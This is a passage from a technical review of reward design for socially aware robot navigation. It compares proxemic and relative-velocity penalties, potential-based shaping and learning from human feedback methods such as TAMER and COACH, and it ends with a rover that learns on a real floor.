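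The explanation for the gain is also doubtful. Kim and colleagues fault the old reward for a ninefold imbalance between two penalties, one for being near a person and one for standing where a person is about to be. But with their printed settings, the penalty for being near a person never exceeds 0.25, while the penalty for standing where someone will be one step later is 5, at least 20 times as large. The wider danger zone may matter more, because the robot earns nothing for progress inside it.

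They also ran the trained policy on a small TurtleBot3 in a space of about 3 by 5 m, with up to four pedestrians. The robot avoided people in the encounters they describe, but it took about 0.22 seconds to make each decision and moved irregularly. They did not collect comfort ratings.

### Penalising closing speed

A distance penalty ignores how fast the robot is approaching, so Maddumage and colleagues make theirs depend on relative velocity. They place each person at the origin and point the $x$ axis in the direction the person is moving relative to the robot. When the robot is ahead of the person on that axis, the penalty is

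$$R=A\,\exp\!\left(-c\left[\frac{x^2}{(v+1)^{1.8}}+(v+1)^{0.2}\,y^2\right]\right)$$

where $v$ is the relative speed, $A$ is negative, and the sizes of the robot and the person fix $A$ and $c$. A small offset then brings the penalty to zero at the edge of the zone. The robot receives only the worst penalty from anyone in the crowd.

The formula stretches the zone along the line of approach and shrinks it slightly to the side. For two discs of radius 0.3 m at rest, the penalty starts at the same 0.2 m gap as before. If each moves toward the other at 1 m/s, it starts at a gap of about 1.55 m. Moving against a stream of people therefore incurs a larger penalty than moving with it. But a robot that matches a nurse's speed and direction has a relative speed of zero, so it can move along with the nurse at a gap of just over 0.2 m without penalty.

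Maddumage and colleagues trained four existing methods with five simulated people and tested them with up to 20, using 500 cases at each crowd size. The baseline was the standard reward with the larger penalty. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Method | 5 people, old → new | 15 people, old → new | 20 people, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
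| LSTM-RL | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| SARL | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.59 |
| SOADRL | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.25 |

Maddumage and colleagues suspected that training in an open space had left SOADRL, which has an extra input for static obstacles, unprepared. Further training among obstacles helped with moderate crowds, but the new reward still did worse with 20 people, at 0.37 against 0.40.

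The social measure was the shortest time to collision in each run. With five people, its average rose from 3.31 to 3.61 seconds for SARL and fell from 3.49 to 3.19 seconds for LSTM-RL. Time to collision is only weak evidence of comfort here. The reward penalises fast approaches, which shorten the time to collision, so a robot trained on it should score well whether or not people feel comfortable around the robot.

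### A comfort field fitted to people

Both of those designs rest on a designer's guess about what bothers people. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *RLSLM*, took their discomfort formula from a model that psychologists had fitted to behavioural experiments:

$$D=\min\!\left(\frac{I_{\text{agent}}\,I_{\text{person}}}{K\,d^2},\;1\right)$$

Each influence $I$ combines a constant, a term for body width and a term that grows when one party faces the other. $K$ is also a fitted value, 10.18. With distances in metres, an agent 1 m away and walking straight at a person causes a discomfort of about 0.23 if it approaches from the front and 0.16 if it approaches from behind. When the two are face to face, discomfort reaches its maximum of 1 at about 0.48 m, near the edge of Hall's intimate zone.

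The agent moves in fixed steps of 45 cm. The reward for each step is up to 1 for progress, minus 1 for energy and minus half the total discomfort. The printed formula adds the discomfort, which would reward crowding people, so a minus sign is presumably missing. A step straight towards the goal has a reward of zero when nobody is near. A step that makes no progress carries about the same penalty as the discomfort from nine steps face to face with someone 1 m away.

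Thirty students and staff then judged the result in virtual reality. They stood among one or three motionless people while an agent walked past, and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The paths from the new reward averaged 4.21, which was 1.12 points above the better of two older rule-based planners.

This is better evidence than a simulated success rate because it comes from people. But the study is limited, since nobody walked and the agent's step length never changed. The comparison also included no robot trained on a simpler reward, so the study can't show that the fitted field works better than a plain distance penalty.

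Kou and colleagues tested the facing term without volunteers, in 42 scenes built for the purpose. The agent crossed in front of a person 5 times with the full reward and 23 times without the term. They also varied the weight on discomfort. The agent took the shortest path when the weight was zero, and its detours became excessive at four times the usual weight.

### A map of personal space

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, turn Hall's four zones into a map. Around each person they add up four bell curves of distance, one for each zone:

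$$\phi(d)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}A_k\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

The peaks lie at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m, with heights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The cost at any spot is $1-e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the sum of $\phi$ over everyone in view, so the reward accounts for groups. The cost is about 0.34 at a spot 0.5 m from one person and about 0.56 midway between two people 1 m apart.

The robot's own cost $C_t$ is a weighted average of the map around it. The reward depends on how that average changes:

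$$r_t=-15\,(C_t-C_{t-1})$$

Soualhi and colleagues tested this term with two navigation methods, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, among 15 simulated people. They compared it with using no social term, with L2B's distance reward, and with the relative-velocity reward from Maddumage and colleagues. The table shows the corridor results, averaged over three training runs.

| Method and social term | Reached goal | Hit someone | Mean closest distance | Travel time |
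|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, none | 72% | 27% | 0.16 m | 13.37 s |
| AttnGraph, relative velocity | 59% | 37% | 0.35 m | 12.79 s |
| AttnGraph, proxemic map | 74% | 23% | 0.67 m | 14.41 s |
| MultiSoc, none | 60% | 38% | 0.19 m | 12.38 s |
| MultiSoc, relative velocity | 77% | 19% | 0.61 m | 15.11 s |
| MultiSoc, proxemic map | 80% | 20% | 0.71 m | 14.52 s |

The map kept the robot further from people with both methods. The relative-velocity reward helped one method and hurt the other, which fits Maddumage and colleagues' mixed results. The closest distances cover only successful runs, so they leave out the runs in which the robot hit someone, which still made up at least one in five with the map.

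The map may also work differently from what its name suggests. The weights in the average fall off very slowly, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 m, so a person 0.3 m away adds only a few per cent more to $C_t$ than a person 1 m away. With these settings, the term mostly measures how crowded the robot's surroundings are. That fits the paths Soualhi and colleagues describe, in which the robot goes wide around the edge of the crowd.

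They also tried zones that followed each person's direction of movement, but circular zones worked better. With AttnGraph in the circle-crossing test, the robot spent 6.55% of its time within 0.45 m of someone when the zones were circular and 11.65% when they were directional. Kou and colleagues found that direction helped, but the people in their study stood still. In a dense moving crowd, directional zones rotate whenever people turn, which may make the penalty harder to learn from.

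Soualhi and colleagues used no human judges for any of this, and they leave a study of people's preferences and a trial on a physical robot to future work.

### Letting simulated people score the robot

People want different amounts of space, and every design so far uses one formula for everyone. Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Integrated Navigation*, let each simulated person nearby issue a reward of their own:

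$$R_i=-0.052\,\lvert v_i-v_{\text{robot}}\rvert-1.1\,[\text{robot inside person } i\text{'s space}]$$

The bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The robot receives the average over the people around it, plus the usual navigation rewards. Each person's space has a hidden radius between 0 and 0.8 m. The robot has to infer it from how the person moves, which is possible because the simulated people try to protect their own space and each other's.

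Over 100 runs with mixed personal-space radii, the robot entered someone's space 34 times. Two comparison robots, trained to keep 0.2 m from everybody, did so 197 and 632 times. Much of that difference came from the test's design, which used margins of up to 0.8 m.

All 15 training runs with the speed term produced a robot that could do the task, compared with only one run without it. Flögel and colleagues also found that a fixed penalty for entering someone's space worked better than a graded one. Soualhi and colleagues argue that such threshold penalties are hard to learn from. The two teams used different networks and crowds, so neither finding establishes which type of penalty is better.

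Averaging has the side effect of reducing the penalty for intruding on one person as the crowd grows. If the robot enters the space of someone who is alone, it loses 1.1 per step. If four other people are nearby and unaffected, and all five opinions count equally, it loses 0.22 per step.

*SINRL* (Tretter, Flögel and colleagues, 2025) reused the scheme with slightly different weights and got less favorable results. In a circle-crossing test, the robot reached its goal in 86.1% of runs with the original type of network and in 98.4% with SARL, the method from *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. The original type still intruded less, with 52 violations against SARL's 203. With a new network trained on the same reward, the robot reached its goal in 99.25% of runs with 27 violations, so the reward alone can't explain how well the robot behaved. The scores also come from simulated people whose preferences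 the designer made up, however individual those scores look.

### What extra terms cost

Each term added to a reward brings at least one new number to choose. The H2INT reward has seven, including the distance from the goal at which the robot is considered to have arrived. Testing every combination of three values for each would take 2,187 training runs. Soualhi and colleagues report 2.7 hours per run for their own training, and at that rate the search would take about 246 days on one machine. Their zones have twelve parameters, not counting any other weights.

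Researchers have begun to automate parts of reward design. *EvoNav* (2026) uses language models to evolve the reward function, and Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) replace the hand-written discomfort term with a learned model. Someone still has to decide what good behaviour is, because an automatic search needs a way to score the robots it produces.

Another problem is that reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward only to speed up learning, can change which behaviour is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in small circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away.

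They proved that a shaping term is safe if it has the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, called the potential, is any function of the state. The proof rests on cancellation. In the discounted sum over a run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

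If the potential is zero when the run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect how the policies rank. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of shaping term changes the best policy in some environments.

The common progress term nearly meets this condition. Take the potential to be $-w$ times the distance to the goal. Then

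$$w\,(d_t-d_{t+1})=\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]-w\,(1-\gamma)\,d_{t+1}$$

The part in brackets is harmless. The rest penalises the robot on every step that it is away from the goal. With H2INT's weight of 4 and a discount factor of 0.99, this penalty is 0.2 per step at 5 m from the goal, eight times the explicit time penalty. Discounting the goal reward also penalises delay, so the designer has penalised delay in three ways, and the robot may hurry more than intended.

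H2INT's progress term also has a gap, because it doesn't apply within 0.25 m of a person. The robot can retreat from its goal there without losing progress reward. Suppose it moves at 1 m/s in quarter-second steps and stays 0.24 m from someone walking away from the goal. Each step back incurs 0.125 in nearness and time penalties. Covering the same ground again, away from the person, adds 1 for progress and subtracts 0.025 for time. Each pair of steps therefore gains the robot 0.85 and leaves it where it started. The robot may never learn to do this, since it needs a pedestrian moving the right way, but the formula as printed allows it.

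Flögel and colleagues avoid that problem by penalising a metre of retreat at 0.2 and rewarding a metre of progress at 0.1. (Their printed formula has the signs reversed.) This also has a drawback, because a robot that backs up 1 m to let a nurse through a doorway and then covers that metre again loses 0.1 overall.

Soualhi and colleagues' proxemic term splits in the same way as the progress term. With a weight of 15 and a discount factor of 0.99, it consists of a harmless shaping part and a penalty of $0.15\,C$ on each step before the last. When the robot leaves a crowded area, it regains most of the reward it lost by entering. The shaping part can still help a robot find good behaviour during a limited training run, and it may well explain the results. But with perfect training, only the small per-step penalty and the final step could affect how the robot treats people. A designer who wants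 a penalty for closeness that the robot can't recover by moving away should therefore apply it on every step, and use the potential-based form only for terms meant to help the robot learn.

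## Using people's reactions as the only reward

A designer who trusts none of these formulas can use people's reactions to the robot as the reward instead. *Learning Proxemics for Personalized Human-Robot Social Interaction* (Patompak, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) used both methods. A simulated robot first learned from a formula, and then a physical Pepper robot learned from people's answers to a spoken question. Akalin and Loutfi noticed this switch from a formula to human feedback.

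### A formula in simulation, an answer in the room

The robot has to visit everyone in a room, coming close enough to each person for a conversation but staying out of their private area. It assigns the space around each person a discomfort level that is highest where the person stands and falls with distance. It adds these levels together into a map, and a path planner looks for a route where discomfort is low.

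Twelve rules set the width of a hill based on the person's gender, distance from the robot and relationship to it (familiar, acquaintance or stranger). The rules are "fuzzy", so someone can count as partly an acquaintance and partly a stranger. Learning changes only three numbers, which mark where the three relationships lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot can raise each number by 0.1, lower it by 0.1 or leave it unchanged. The reward therefore tunes the map rather than the steering, which the planner handles.

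In simulation, the reward is

$$R=\frac{k_1\,ID}{k_2\,UD+c}$$

The interaction degree, $ID$, represents how easily the robot can interact with people along its path, and the unacceptable degree, $UD$, represents their discomfort. The weights are $k_1$ and $k_2$, and $c$ prevents division by zero. The simulator reads both degrees from a preset map of comfort. The table gives their averages before and after learning, with an illustrative reward calculated by setting all three constants to 1.

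| People in the room | $ID$ | $UD$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.68 → 5.79 | 0.97 → 0.25 | 2.88 → 4.62 |
| 4 | 5.57 → 7.61 | 1.88 → 0.23 | 1.93 → 6.18 |
| 5 | 5.27 → 6.66 | 3.41 → 1.00 | 1.19 → 3.33 |

With four people, the calculation is

$$R_{\text{before}}=\frac{5.570}{1.883+1}\approx 1.93 \qquad R_{\text{after}}=\frac{7.610}{0.232+1}\approx 6.18$$

The reward roughly triples, mostly because discomfort falls. If only $UD$ had changed, the reward would have reached 4.52, and if only $ID$ had changed, 2.64. The size of the gain also depends on $c$, a constant that prevents division by zero but also sets how much the robot gains by removing the last traces of discomfort. With $c$ at 0.1, the reward would rise from 2.81 to 22.9, about eightfold.

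Both terms of this reward come from the same map, so it is simpler than it looks. If the discomfort at a point on the path is $f$, that point adds $f$ to $UD$ and subtracts $f$ from $ID$. When the number of path points within range of people is fixed, one term falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Only the range limit gives the robot a reason to approach anyone, because points beyond it add nothing to either term.

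After learning, the robot's map matched the preset one exactly. With four people, the average error fell from 0.059 to 0. But Patompak and colleagues had built the preset map from their own earlier model, the same kind the robot was fitting. The correct values for the three relationships were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The robot started from 0, 0.5 and 1 and moved in steps of 0.1, so it could reach the exact values in only five steps. The result shows that the procedure can recover three numbers, but it isn't evidence that real people's discomfort follows the model.

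Five people then took part in the test with Pepper. The robot approached each person and asked a question, and the spoken answer became a positive or negative reward. Pepper started too far from four of them and too close to the fifth. By the end, it stood between the edge of the private area and the outer limit for comfortable conversation with all five.

Even this simple signal needed interpretation, because a "no" could mean that the robot should come closer or that it should back away. Patompak and colleagues therefore gave the reward a separate sign for each of the two boundaries. When Pepper stood too far away, the setting for conversation received a negative reward and the setting for the private area a positive one. When it stood too close, the signs were reversed. They also counted a barely noticeable response as negative.

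The result is encouraging, but the test was small and included no comparison robot. Patompak and colleagues also don't explain how they measured the boundaries that defined success.

People's answers also could not correct the map's rules about gender. In four of the six combinations of distance and relationship, the rules place women in a more distant zone than men. For a nearby acquaintance, for example, the robot uses the far part of the personal zone if the person is a man and the social zone if the person is a woman. Patompak and colleagues gave the robot each person's gender in advance, and learning never alters the rules. If a man and a woman with the same relationship to Pepper both asked it to come closer, it could adjust the setting they shared, but it would still apply a different rule to each of them.

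### Asking people or watching them

A spoken answer is explicit feedback, a judgement that someone gives on purpose. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, compares such judgements with other ways of teaching a robot, including demonstrations and rankings. Judgements are easy to give, and a robot can combine them with its own trial and error. But they rarely tell the robot what to do differently. Two people may judge the same action in opposite ways, and one person may judge it differently when paying less attention.

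Implicit feedback is a judgement that the robot infers from spontaneous behaviour, such as stepping back or looking away. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues built a robot that learned this way in 2005 and returned to the work in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (2008). The robot reduced small signals, such as shifts of the person's body and gaze, to one number for discomfort. It used that number to adjust how close it stood, how it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements.

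The robot learned by policy gradient, a method in which it tries small variations on its current settings, compares the resulting scores, and shifts each setting slightly in the direction that scored better. It might stand a little further back and move a little faster on one trial, then stand further back and move more slowly on the next. Over enough trials, the effect of each setting becomes clear, so the robot can adjust several settings at once using a single score per trial.

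Mitsunaga and colleagues report that the robot adapted to individual preferences in a test with twelve people. They called the test an experiment in 2005 and a pilot study in 2008. "Pilot study" is more accurate because the test was so small.

Body movement is an especially awkward signal for learning how much distance to keep. A person who steps back from a robot shows discomfort but also removes its cause, so the robot's next reading may look fine even though the robot has not corrected anything.

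A robot could also get its reward from people's facial expressions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained points for picking up passengers and lost them for hitting roadblocks and parked cars. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care. A neural network learned to predict the points from their faces. Ten new people then watched a taxi that learned from their expressions as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi driving at random, and in seven it ended up favouring a set of rewards that led to the best behaviour.

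People found the task hard too. Six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of event by value by watching the recorded faces, without knowing which was which, and only one did significantly better than chance. The people whose faces were recorded also sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch the taxi, whereas a nurse in a corridor is usually thinking about something else.

In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) tested how well other people and machine-learning models could predict a person's ratings of a robot guide from eight seconds of recorded behaviour. Sixty people in virtual reality followed the robot through a warehouse with simulated pedestrians. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or set off in the wrong direction. The simulation paused at intervals so that the follower could rate the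 robot from 1 to 5 for competence, surprise and clarity of intent.

People who saw only a rendering of the follower's face guessed the competence rating correctly 19% of the time, about chance on a five-point scale. Accuracy was 40% for people who saw a plot of everyone's movements and 42% for those who saw both. The best model reached 33% from faces and 52% from movements, but adding faces to movements did not improve its accuracy.

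The models were much better at predicting whether a follower rated the robot's performance as poor or acceptable than at predicting the exact rating. Zhang and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For followers who were not in the training data, the average score was 0.25 on the five-point scale and 0.62 on the two-way split. This is a practical reason to use a yes-or-no reward, since the robot can't reliably predict the finer ratings.

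They also ran a trial on the Yale campus, where 45 passers-by agreed to follow a real robot. The two-way scores were between 0.58 and 0.61 but varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.40. The researchers didn't use faces in this trial, partly because the robot's cameras often didn't capture them.

It is unclear how much of this success depends on people's reactions. The movement data in the warehouse included the robot's position and its goal, so a model could detect that the robot was driving away from the goal without using any data about the follower. Such a model may help detect obvious failures, but it is less likely to detect when a robot makes someone uneasy while heading efficiently towards its goal. The robot did not learn from the predictions in either setting, although Zhang and colleagues suggest using them as rewards in future.

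### What "good" means

Suppose a nurse presses a "good" button as the robot moves aside. The designer has to decide what the robot should conclude from this.

The simplest choice is to count the press as a reward of 1 and have the robot maximize its total reward. But if the nurse praises the robot for moving aside and does nothing when it moves back, the robot can collect more praise by repeatedly moving aside and back. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) refers to earlier research in which human feedback often led to such loops. A person who gives feedback as a reward therefore has to watch for loopholes, just as a designer does when writing a reward formula.

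In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a method that treats each button press as a judgement of what the robot has just done. It trains a model to predict the feedback each action would receive in each situation, then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. The robot doesn't add up future praise, so it has less reason to create chances to earn more of it.

TAMER assumes an action gets the same feedback however the robot usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Some people had a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some had an "alright" dog that took a long route around them, and some had a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. After two rounds, every dog took the long route, and people rated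 its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

The step was identical in all three groups, but the average rating was 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it wasn't. Ratings varied widely within each group, and the alright and good groups didn't differ reliably, but people clearly rated the formerly bad dogs higher. In the corridor experiment with Pepper, people's comfort similarly depended on whether each pass was wider or narrower than the last.

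MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for feedback of this kind. It treats a press as advice on the robot's current policy. The quantity they have in mind is the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if it follows that policy in state $s$ as well. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the robot normally does in that state.

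As an invented example, suppose the expected return is 0.2 for driving straight at the nurse, 0.5 for slowing down and 0.8 for moving aside early. For a robot that always drives straight, slowing down has an advantage of 0.3 and deserves praise. For a robot that always moves aside early, slowing down has an advantage of −0.3 and deserves criticism. TAMER would receive both judgements as labels for the same action and would learn a value somewhere between them.

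COACH uses the feedback $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the size of each change to them. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$, the chance of choosing the action, keeps common actions from becoming more likely just because they are chosen more often. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback matches the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

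That condition is hard to meet in a corridor, because the trainer has to know how the robot usually behaves to judge whether it has improved. Ward staff who see it every day may know this, but a visitor who sees it once can only compare it with other robots or with people. COACH therefore seems better suited to regular users than to passers-by.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the two methods on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it to perform five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed on the two that combined several skills, because new feedback tended to overwrite old feedback.

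In one test, TAMER got worse after praise. The trainer had used many quick reward presses to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and had also taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it with a single press. That press was worth less than the earlier burst, so the predicted feedback for staying still fell below that for moving. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the behaviour.

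This comparison favours COACH somewhat, because the trainer used the strategies that COACH is meant to support. The robot was also moving around objects, so the test can't show how well either method would work around people who move and react.

### Late answers and missing ones

People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, and their TurtleBot made 6 to 24 further decisions in that time. If a robot and a nurse approach each other at 1 m/s each, the gap between them shrinks by 0.4 to 1.6 m before the nurse's complaint arrives. A complaint about an abrupt swerve could then penalize a later action instead of the swerve.

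TAMER spreads each judgement over the actions in that window. COACH applies feedback to the action a fixed number of steps back, and to earlier actions through a fading record called an eligibility trace. On the TurtleBot, an ordinary button press mostly affected actions from the previous second, because its influence halved about every 0.45 seconds. The influence of a stronger button, worth 4, took almost four minutes to halve, so pressing it rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

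Facial reactions are harder to match to an event because, as Cui and colleagues note, people may react some time after it or in anticipation of it. Pepper avoided much of this problem by standing still and asking, which works for learning a conversation distance but not for judging a pass that lasts a second.

A robot also gets few answers from the people it meets. In *CueLearner* (2025), the researchers gave a navigation policy 500 pieces of advice in under 40 minutes, marking each action as right or as needing to turn clockwise or anticlockwise. This was enough to start the learning, and the policy then guided a four-legged ANYmal robot through obstacle courses. But the advice came from the researchers, and the training took place entirely in simulation. A robot that got one answer per encounter with a nurse would need 500 encounters to collect the same amount of feedback.

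Unreliable answers make this worse. If each yes or no were correct 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the robot would need 15 answers about the same kind of pass for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If each were correct only 60% of the time, it would need about 65.

People also give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainer may be tired or may see nothing left to correct, and the robot can't easily tell which. The designer therefore has to choose how to treat silence. COACH leaves the policy unchanged, while Patompak and colleagues counted a barely noticeable response as a complaint. Counting silence as a complaint could penalize the robot wrongly, since a nurse who walks past Pepper without a word might be content.

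One remedy is to remind people to give feedback. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) had people play a fast video game alongside a small humanoid robot. They could press one of two keys to tell the robot it was doing a good or bad job. In two of the six games, the robot asked for feedback, either before or after it changed its style of play. The timing of the reminder affected when people gave feedback. Its wording, which stressed either the robot or the team, affected how they felt about the robot and about giving feedback. The robot didn't adapt to the feedback during the games, so the study tested only how to get feedback. Its conditions were still closer to those in a hospital than most training experiments are, because people had a task besides giving feedback.

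Another remedy is to train the people who give the rewards. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes a course in which people learn to assign numerical rewards to a robot reaching for a target. A display shows the ideal reward beside each score they give, and the lessons vary the robot's distance from the target and the size and direction of its movement. Learners discover that direction has no effect on this reward, although most people would expect it to matter. The course may make scores more consistent, but it needs a correct formula to teach from, and designers of socially aware navigation ask people for rewards because they lack such a formula.

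### Other causes and other people

People near a robot may be reacting to something else. Zhang and colleagues note that a follower who looks down could be watching the robot or checking the floor. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, amusement or frustration. They also warn that distracted users would affect what the robot learns in unexpected ways, because their system can't separate reactions to it from other reactions.

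Some people also deliberately test the robot. In the main study for *Look Further*, 42 people met a delivery robot in a residential building, and the researchers excluded one who had behaved provocatively towards it. They could do this because they analysed the results afterwards, whereas a robot that learns as it goes would already have used that person's reactions.

In interviews for the same study, many participants also said they had barely felt any difference between the robot's behaviours. Having the robot detect people from further away improved their impression of it in one part of the study, but not in the residential setting, where visibility was limited. If people hardly notice a change in behaviour, the robot is unlikely to learn which version is better from single yes-or-no answers.

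It also matters who gives the feedback. *Point of View* showed people identical robot paths in virtual reality from an outside view and from two positions within the scene, one near the robot and one further away. Ratings of how sociable and how disturbing the robot seemed differed significantly between viewpoints. Button presses from a supervisor watching at the end of the corridor are therefore a poor substitute for feedback from the nurse the robot is passing.

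Most bystanders never give feedback. In the campus trial, other people sometimes walked past, but only the follower rated the robot. If such ratings were the only reward, a robot could learn to earn high ratings by giving its follower plenty of room, and it would receive no penalty for cutting in front of everyone else. A distance penalty in a simulator is crude, but it covers everyone the robot can detect.

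### Why one signal can still be worth having

The best argument for asking people is that their answers reflect the tastes of the person the robot is actually dealing with. A formula fitted to the average of 32 volunteers may suit none of the people in a given corridor. Answers can also cover things that nobody thought to measure. Pepper's built-in model started the robot at the wrong distance for all five people, and their answers corrected the distance.

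In principle, this approach also needs no theory of what makes people comfortable, but a robot that learned to steer from yes-or-no answers alone would need far more of them than people passing through a corridor are likely to give. Pepper could learn from brief conversations because its map already contained assumptions about personal space, which left only three numbers to adjust. People's answers can't change these assumptions, which include different zones for men and women.

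The approach is therefore most promising when the same person uses the robot every day and only a few settings are left to learn. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a robotic wheelchair that adjusts its movement to its user's feedback. The user has a reason to give feedback, knows how the chair usually behaves and can correct it over many weeks. Passers-by have none of these advantages, so the wheelchair would still need another rule for them.

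Implicit and explicit feedback can also work together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot could watch for signs that it is doing badly and ask the person only when it finds some. The robot would ask fewer questions, and it could use the answers to improve its later guesses. Such a system would need examples to learn from, and Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios*, propose using language models to reduce the number needed. Candon combines the two kinds of feedback in a pizza-making task, where the person's own actions are the implicit feedback and button presses are the explicit feedback. In a corridor, the equivalent action would be a change of path, but a nurse may also change path because the door is on the other side.

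## Using a fixed numeric reward on a physical robot

A robot can also keep learning among people without asking them anything. The designer picks a few events that the robot can detect, such as reaching the goal, touching something, coming too near a person or having a human take over the controls, and gives each one a fixed number. Akalin and Loutfi mention these preset values alongside user feedback. The reward depends on what the robot's sensors pick up.

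Kabir and Mysorewala report that every navigation study they cover rewards arrival and penalises both collisions and coming too close. A team can therefore reuse these terms from simulation if the robot can sense the events. Learning safely from so few attempts is harder. *SocNavGym* (2023), which presents a social navigation simulator, calls real-world learning unfeasible because the usual methods need too much data and don't guarantee safety. The teams that have tried it started with a robot that could already navigate, or had a person ready to take over.

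### A learned correction to a fixed policy

Nagahisa and colleagues taught a wheeled rover to cross an area where two people were walking. Their method, incremental residual reinforcement learning, adds two velocities together at every step:

$$u_t = a^{\text{base}}_t + a^{\text{res}}_t$$

The first comes from the social force model, which serves as a fixed base policy. The second is a correction learned by a neural network. The robot therefore moves sensibly from the start, and the network only has to fix what the base policy gets wrong.

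"Incremental" means the network learns from each step immediately and then discards the data. Many other methods store past experience and replay it in batches, which takes more memory and computing power than a small robot can easily provide. In simulation with five pedestrians, the base policy reached its goal in about 80% of runs without the correction and about 98% with it, close to the best methods that replay stored experience.

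The rover used the standard four-case reward formula, unchanged from simulation. This is a counterexample to Akalin and Loutfi's pattern, although the simulated reward was already simple.

The experiment had four stages:

1. The robot trained for 100,000 episodes in simulation with two cooperative pedestrians, who knew where it was and moved to avoid it.
2. The team tested the rover with two pedestrians who took no account of it, in 50 runs with virtual pedestrians and 30 with physical ones.
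3. The rover learned for another 100 episodes.
4. The team repeated both tests.

In the third stage, the rover drove across a real floor, but the pedestrians were simulated. Nagahisa and colleagues explain that long sessions with physical pedestrians were impractical. At about 8 seconds per episode, the extra training took roughly 13 minutes of driving. At that rate, the 100,000 simulated episodes would have taken more than nine days.

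| Test | Reached goal | Collided | Travel time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual pedestrians, 50 runs | 52% → 82% | 44% → 18% | 6.56 → 7.30 s | 0.276 → 0.537 |
| Physical pedestrians, 30 runs | 40% → 60% | 60% → 40% | 8.75 → 9.01 s | 0.129 → 0.299 |

The result with virtual pedestrians is fairly reliable. If the extra training had made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about one time in a hundred.

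The physical tests were too few to establish much about how the rover behaves around pedestrians. It collided in 18 of 30 runs before the extra training and 12 of 30 afterwards, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The data are consistent with anything from a 45-point fall in the collision rate to a 5-point rise. The team would have needed nearly 100 runs before training and as many after it to have a good chance of confirming a fall from 60% to 40%. Even if the improvement is real, a robot that hits someone in 40% of its runs is far from ready for a hospital.

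Using virtual pedestrians also kept detection errors out of the reward during those 100 episodes, because the program already knew where the pedestrians were. The experiment tests whether a physical robot can learn on a real floor, but not whether it can learn from a reward based on measurements of real people.

### Why the robot learned to wait

Before the extra training, the rover tended to cut in front of pedestrians. Afterwards it waited for them to pass, which made its runs slightly longer. The reward was the same throughout, but the pedestrians' behavior had changed.

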